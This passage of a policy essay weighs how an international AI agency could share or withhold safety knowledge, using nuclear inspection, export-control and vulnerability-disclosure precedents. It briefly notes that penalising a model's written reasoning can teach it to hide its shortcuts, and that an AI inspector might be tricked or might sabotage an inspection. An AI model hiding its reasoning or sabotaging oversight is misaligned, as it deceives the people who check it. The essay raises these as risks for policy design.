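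Outsiders can do without the agency's safety knowledge only while a ban stops them from building advanced AI. A state that secretly broke the ban would have a very dangerous model and little of the knowledge needed to keep it safe. Compartmentalizing information within the laboratory could also cause accidents, as it nearly did at Oak Ridge. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentrating safety research in one place might slow it, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

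### Who may look at a bomb design

Nuclear inspectors have long had to verify weapons information that most of them are not allowed to see. The IAEA's inspectors come from more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons, and its Statute prohibits it from spreading weapon designs. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes how the agency handled this in South Africa and Libya.

South Africa announced in 1993 that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. The IAEA happened to employ one vetted American weapons engineer, Kelley, who investigated the claim in about 30 days of fieldwork. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and turned out to have drawings for a bomb. Member states agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-armed countries, would examine the drawings. The inspectors used what they learned to search for equipment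 that could build the bomb. Their colleagues could account for Libya's uranium without seeing the drawings.

In both countries, people from nuclear-armed states did the work that involved weapon designs. This made sense because a country that already has the bomb gains little from another country's crude design. An AI agency could do the same with test questions about weapons.

Using American or Chinese inspectors would work badly for training recipes. American and Chinese companies could use each other's recipes immediately, so inspectors from those countries have the most to gain. An engineer from a country without a leading AI company might be a safer choice, if the agency could find one with enough experience to understand the recipe.

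### A green light instead of a measurement

Inspectors can sometimes check a secret object without seeing it. An information barrier is a device that measures the object, compares the measurement with agreed criteria and displays only a yes or a no. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two governments, describes one that they built together.

An inspector places the device's detector next to a sealed container. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming out, which differ from one radioactive material to another. Software compares the recorded energies with those expected from the material the owner says is inside. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is missing or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the measurements.

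In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power taking apart a bomb and Britain played a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the core of the bomb, so nobody could learn a real secret. The British inspectors handed over their phones and watches, changed their clothes, and took notes on numbered pads that their hosts read afterwards.

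A green light is easy to fake, so both sides have to trust the device. Britain and Norway designed it together from ordinary components that are easy to examine. The inspectors could ask the hosts to swap any module for a spare, then take the original away to study. After a measurement, the inspectors could examine every part except the module that had processed the data.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that a hidden backdoor in inspection equipment could let an inspector steal secrets or let the warhead's owner fake a pass, and that it may never be possible to rule one out. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips because their parts are too small. Its experiment used simpler analogue circuits,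 which reliably distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake.

Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested parts of a method in which the owner preloads sets of detectors with the exact negative of a genuine warhead's pattern. Scanning a genuine warhead then fills every detector to the same level, so the inspector sees no pattern, while a fake leaves a visible one. To stop the owner from loading a negative that matches the fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead already known to be real.

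An AI agency could use an information barrier to test whether a model can explain how to make a weapon. The developer would see only a pass or a fail, and the government that wrote the questions would never see the model's weights. Each result reveals at most one bit of information, so ten tests can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. A score from 0 to 100 could reveal nearly seven bits. The agency should therefore limit how often a developer may take the test, and it should report the result as coarsely as it can.

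Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests a similar arrangement for inspecting computer code. An AI system would read all the code a company writes and report only whether any of it breaks the rules. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system read all the code, that nobody had tricked it and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection.

These barriers would be harder to trust than the British and Norwegian one because they would have to run on modern digital chips. Inspectors can compare a warhead with one known to be genuine, but nobody has an AI model known to be safe that could serve as a similar reference. The nuclear versions are also still experimental. According to Kelley, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed information barriers between 1996 and 2002, declared the project a success and never used them. As of May 2026, no state had tried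 to verify the dismantling of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement.

### The export rule that caught defenders

A badly worded restriction can keep people from helping each other, even when it is meant to protect them. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added tools for "intrusion software" to its list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Scher calls this the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software.

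But the list also covered the technology for developing intrusion software. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short attack to prove the flaw is real, and an explanation of that attack could count as such technology. When the US government published its draft rule in 2015, security companies objected that they might need an export licence to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product, or to discuss a flaw with their own staff abroad. The government withdrew the draft and asked the other members to change the list.

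In December 2017 they exempted the disclosure of software flaws and responses to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in 2022, nine years after the original decision.

The original wording described what the technology did, and attackers and defenders use much the same technology. The exemptions also consider why someone is sharing it. An AI agency would face the same problem if it restricted "methods for getting around a model's safeguards", which testers need as much as criminals do. It could avoid some of these problems by asking testers to check a draft rule against their last few months of email. People can also lie about their purpose to qualify for an exemption. A spyware company can call a sale "incident response", for example, so the agency would have to check the recipient too.

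### Giving defenders a head start

Software companies have a well-tested way to share dangerous information, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details, often 90 days away. The maker writes and distributes a fix, and the finder then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and look for similar flaws. Without the deadline, some makers would leave the flaw unfixed for years. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the finder may publish much sooner.

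Suppose 1,000 hospitals need to fix a security flaw, and each week half of the remaining hospitals install the fix. Publishing details of the flaw immediately would expose all 1,000. Publishing after four weeks would expose about 63, and waiting a fifth week would protect only about 31 more. Meanwhile, attackers might find the flaw, and hospitals that missed the private notice would not know they were in danger. Most of the benefit of waiting comes early, so an open-ended delay is hard to justify.

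This procedure is less useful when no quick repair exists, as with a weakness in a widely used method of encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and the other described a new attack that would run on a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the findings and concluded that the attack did not break the two main American standards, although it expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption.

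The assessment was probably as useful to most readers as the papers. Few people who run a bank's computers can judge a proof about lattices, and some might have put off replacing their older, weaker encryption in response to the news.

In the same week, American officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other, unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these were separate from Anthropic's work, The Record reported, and the American officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A company could follow this advice without knowing how any attack worked, but it had to trust the officials because outside cryptographers had nothing to check. Secrecy was easier to defend here because an attacker might have been able to use the discoveries before most organisations had switched.

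### Seven questions for each item

An agency could combine these precedents in a short written procedure. For each item, its staff would answer seven questions.

1. How much safer would it make other people? Staff should ask the likely recipients what they already know, since a warning that every laboratory has heard is worth little.
2. How much would it help someone build a more powerful system or do harm? For a training method, the developer can measure a model's general ability before and after using it.
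3. Can the result travel without the method? People can often act on a warning, a score or a green light without knowing what produced it.
4. Could the agency correct a mistake? When in doubt, it should start with a small group, because it can widen the circle later.
5. Who would receive it? The agency needs to know what else a recipient could do with the item, how well it keeps secrets, and whether feeling safer would lead it to move faster.
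6. How long should everyone else wait? A delay needs a purpose, such as finishing a repair, and an end date.
7. When will somebody reconsider the decision, and what would change it?

Asking the third question can prevent a lot of argument. If part of an item is plainly harmless and useful, the agency can share that part immediately and debate only the rest.

Staff could settle the easy cases within a few days and send the others to a small panel that includes experts from rival states. The panel would sometimes deadlock, and a sensible rule for ties would be to release warnings but withhold technical instructions. A warning delayed until the next review may come after the accident it was meant to prevent, while instructions withheld by mistake can still be released then.

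The agency would also need its sources' permission to share what they tell it. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence services commonly share secrets on the condition that the recipient tells nobody else without the supplier's consent. Companies would probably insist on the same condition, and Thurnherr warns that they may stop confiding in an institute that shares too widely, at least where no law compels them. The agency could accept this condition for recipes but negotiate an exception for warnings about dangers. A company could then remove trade secrets from a warning but not block it, much as ICAO's rules let countries comment on a crash report but not delete its findings.

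The agency should send warnings to every member unconditionally, even if it rewards restraint with valuable technology, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled.

### Five items

| Item | Safety gain to others | Capability spillover | What can travel by itself | Who gets it, and when | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a training error | High for anyone about to repeat it | Very low | The whole warning | Everyone, within days | None needed |
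| Full alignment recipe | Possibly high, but uncertain | High | A description, test results, examples of good behaviour | Serious developers get the description; few or none get the rest | 6 months |
| Evaluation software | Moderate, and highest for new institutes | Low | The software without hazardous questions | Everyone, after a short check | Each major version |
| Weapons-related test questions | High before a model's release | High | A pass or a fail | Cleared experts get the questions; developers get the result | 1 year |
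| Incident log with an unfixed flaw | High | High until the repair | The cause and the safeguard that failed | The software's maker and the victims at once; developers within days; the public after the repair | 90 days at most |

The ratings are judgements, and a particular item could easily deserve a different rating. One easy case is a warning that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its shortcuts. Staff would mainly need to check the material accompanying the warning. A laboratory might illustrate its mistake with detailed charts of a training run, and a competitor could learn more from the charts than from the warning.

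The alignment recipe is the hardest of the five, because the laboratory that most needs it may also be the most likely to use it for something else. The agency could copy Urenco, whose customers run its centrifuges as sealed machines. A developer would send its model to a secure data centre, where staff would apply the recipe and return the trained model. The developer would get a safer model without receiving the exercises, the reward model or the code.

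Most companies would refuse to hand over their weights, which are worth even more than the recipe. Companies that intend to publish their weights anyway, including the Chinese developers of some of the largest open-weight models, have much less to lose. These companies could still learn something about the recipe by comparing the model before and after training. The agency could reduce this risk by offering the service only for recipes that are at least a few months old.

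Publishing evaluation software needs little debate, because the UK's institute has done it since 2024. Software often comes with examples, though, so a short check is still worthwhile. A program for running hacking tests might include a finished scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking, and that scaffold belongs with the restricted methods.

The agency may never need to hold a copy of the weapons questions. A nuclear-armed government could test its own country's models, as the US government did with Anthropic's, and tell the agency only whether each model passed. Rival governments would then have to believe one another's results until someone built an information barrier they all trusted. At the yearly review, experts could retire questions whose answers had become public, and other institutes could then use them as practice material.

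The agency should split the incident log on the first day, because only investigators need all of it, as in the Hugging Face case. If the software's maker has not fixed the flaw after 90 days, the panel should decide whether users would be safer knowing about it.

### Officials who withhold too much

Even careful, well-meaning officials will tend to keep too much secret. They may lose their jobs if they release something harmful, but if they withhold a useful warning, they will probably never hear about the accident it could have prevented.

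Scher and colleagues report that the American government treated cryptographic techniques as military equipment until 1996, which hindered private companies from developing and using them. Under a separate law from 1951, it has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography, which can forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. Some of this secrecy may have helped American intelligence services read foreign messages, but the restrictions also held back techniques that ordinary people needed to protect their bank transfers and medical records.

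Secrecy can also destroy knowledge. The IAEA allowed only a few people in Vienna to see its inspection reports from South Africa. Kelley writes that the agency lost the files on day-to-day operations in the late 1990s and shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008. Most of that experience is now gone, although another country may one day ask inspectors to do the same job.

The best protection against needless secrecy is probably an expiry date on every restriction. When the date arrives, the agency would release the item unless someone signed a new reason for withholding it. The agency could exempt weapons knowledge from automatic release but still review it. It could also publish how many items it had withheld and for how long, and let researchers appeal to people who had not made the original decision.

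Some officials would also misuse the power deliberately. Scher warns that governments could use the tools for policing AI research to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate work. For instance, a government might suppress evidence that its leading company's model is unsafe by labeling it dangerous capability research. The rules should rule out embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, and appeal panels should include people from outside the country concerned.

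### Leaks and distrust

Some of the agency's staff would eventually leak. If 200 people can read a recipe and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent in one year and 63 percent over five years. With ten readers, the five-year chance is about 5 percent. According to Kelley, ordinary IAEA employees have no formal vetting or security clearance. An AI agency would need stricter rules for anyone who handled recipes.

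The agency would be safer still if it held very few methods itself. It could keep a register of who has which method and arrange for the owner to help a particular laboratory directly, which would leave much less for anyone to steal from the agency.

Some leaks are useful, because an employee can reveal that the agency is hiding a serious danger. Hausenloy and colleagues would punish breaches of secrecy with prison, while the treaty by Scher and colleagues would void any confidentiality agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation. An agency could do both by punishing people who give technical secrets to a competitor and protecting those who report a danger to designated outside investigators.

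Rival governments may distrust the agency even if nobody leaks. In 2025 the IAEA complained that Iran had collected and analysed confidential IAEA documents, while Iran accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel. If a government believes such an accusation, it will show inspectors as little as possible, whether or not the accusation is true.

Giving the United States and China identical information, as in the draft treaty, would remove one source of suspicion between them. Staff from both countries could also jointly sign each decision to share information, and the agency could show every member a list of what it had shared, with whom and why. None of this would persuade a government to hand over its most valuable secrets, but most warnings don't require as much trust. For example, a laboratory can test for itself whether penalising a model's reasoning makes the model hide things,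 even if it distrusts the sender's motives.

### Methods rebuilt from a summary

The procedure relies heavily on sending results without methods, and capable AI systems make that less safe. A summary of which approach worked, and roughly how well, saves a competitor from trying the approaches that failed. AI agents can then write the code and run the experiments. Samyani and Jozdien had some success rebuilding OpenAI's method for making models more truthful, even though OpenAI had kept the details private.

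The experiments can be too small for inspectors to notice. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Other ideas are harder to reproduce, because many that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some important methods show their full benefit only at a large scale. A competitor without many chips could read about such a method and still be unable to make it work.

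The agency could test a summary before releasing it. Staff would give the summary to a strong AI system on secure machines, with a fixed budget of computing power, and ask the system to rebuild the method it describes. If the system succeeded, they would treat the summary like the method itself. A failure would be weaker evidence, because next year's system might succeed, so the agency should repeat the test before sharing the summary more widely.

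If most methods turn out to be easy to reproduce, keeping them secret will delay rivals by only weeks or months. The agency would then do better to share alignment methods fairly freely and rely on controls over chips and weights to limit who can build dangerous systems. It would have to be stricter about methods for making weapons, because an attacker might learn which approach to try from even a one-line summary.
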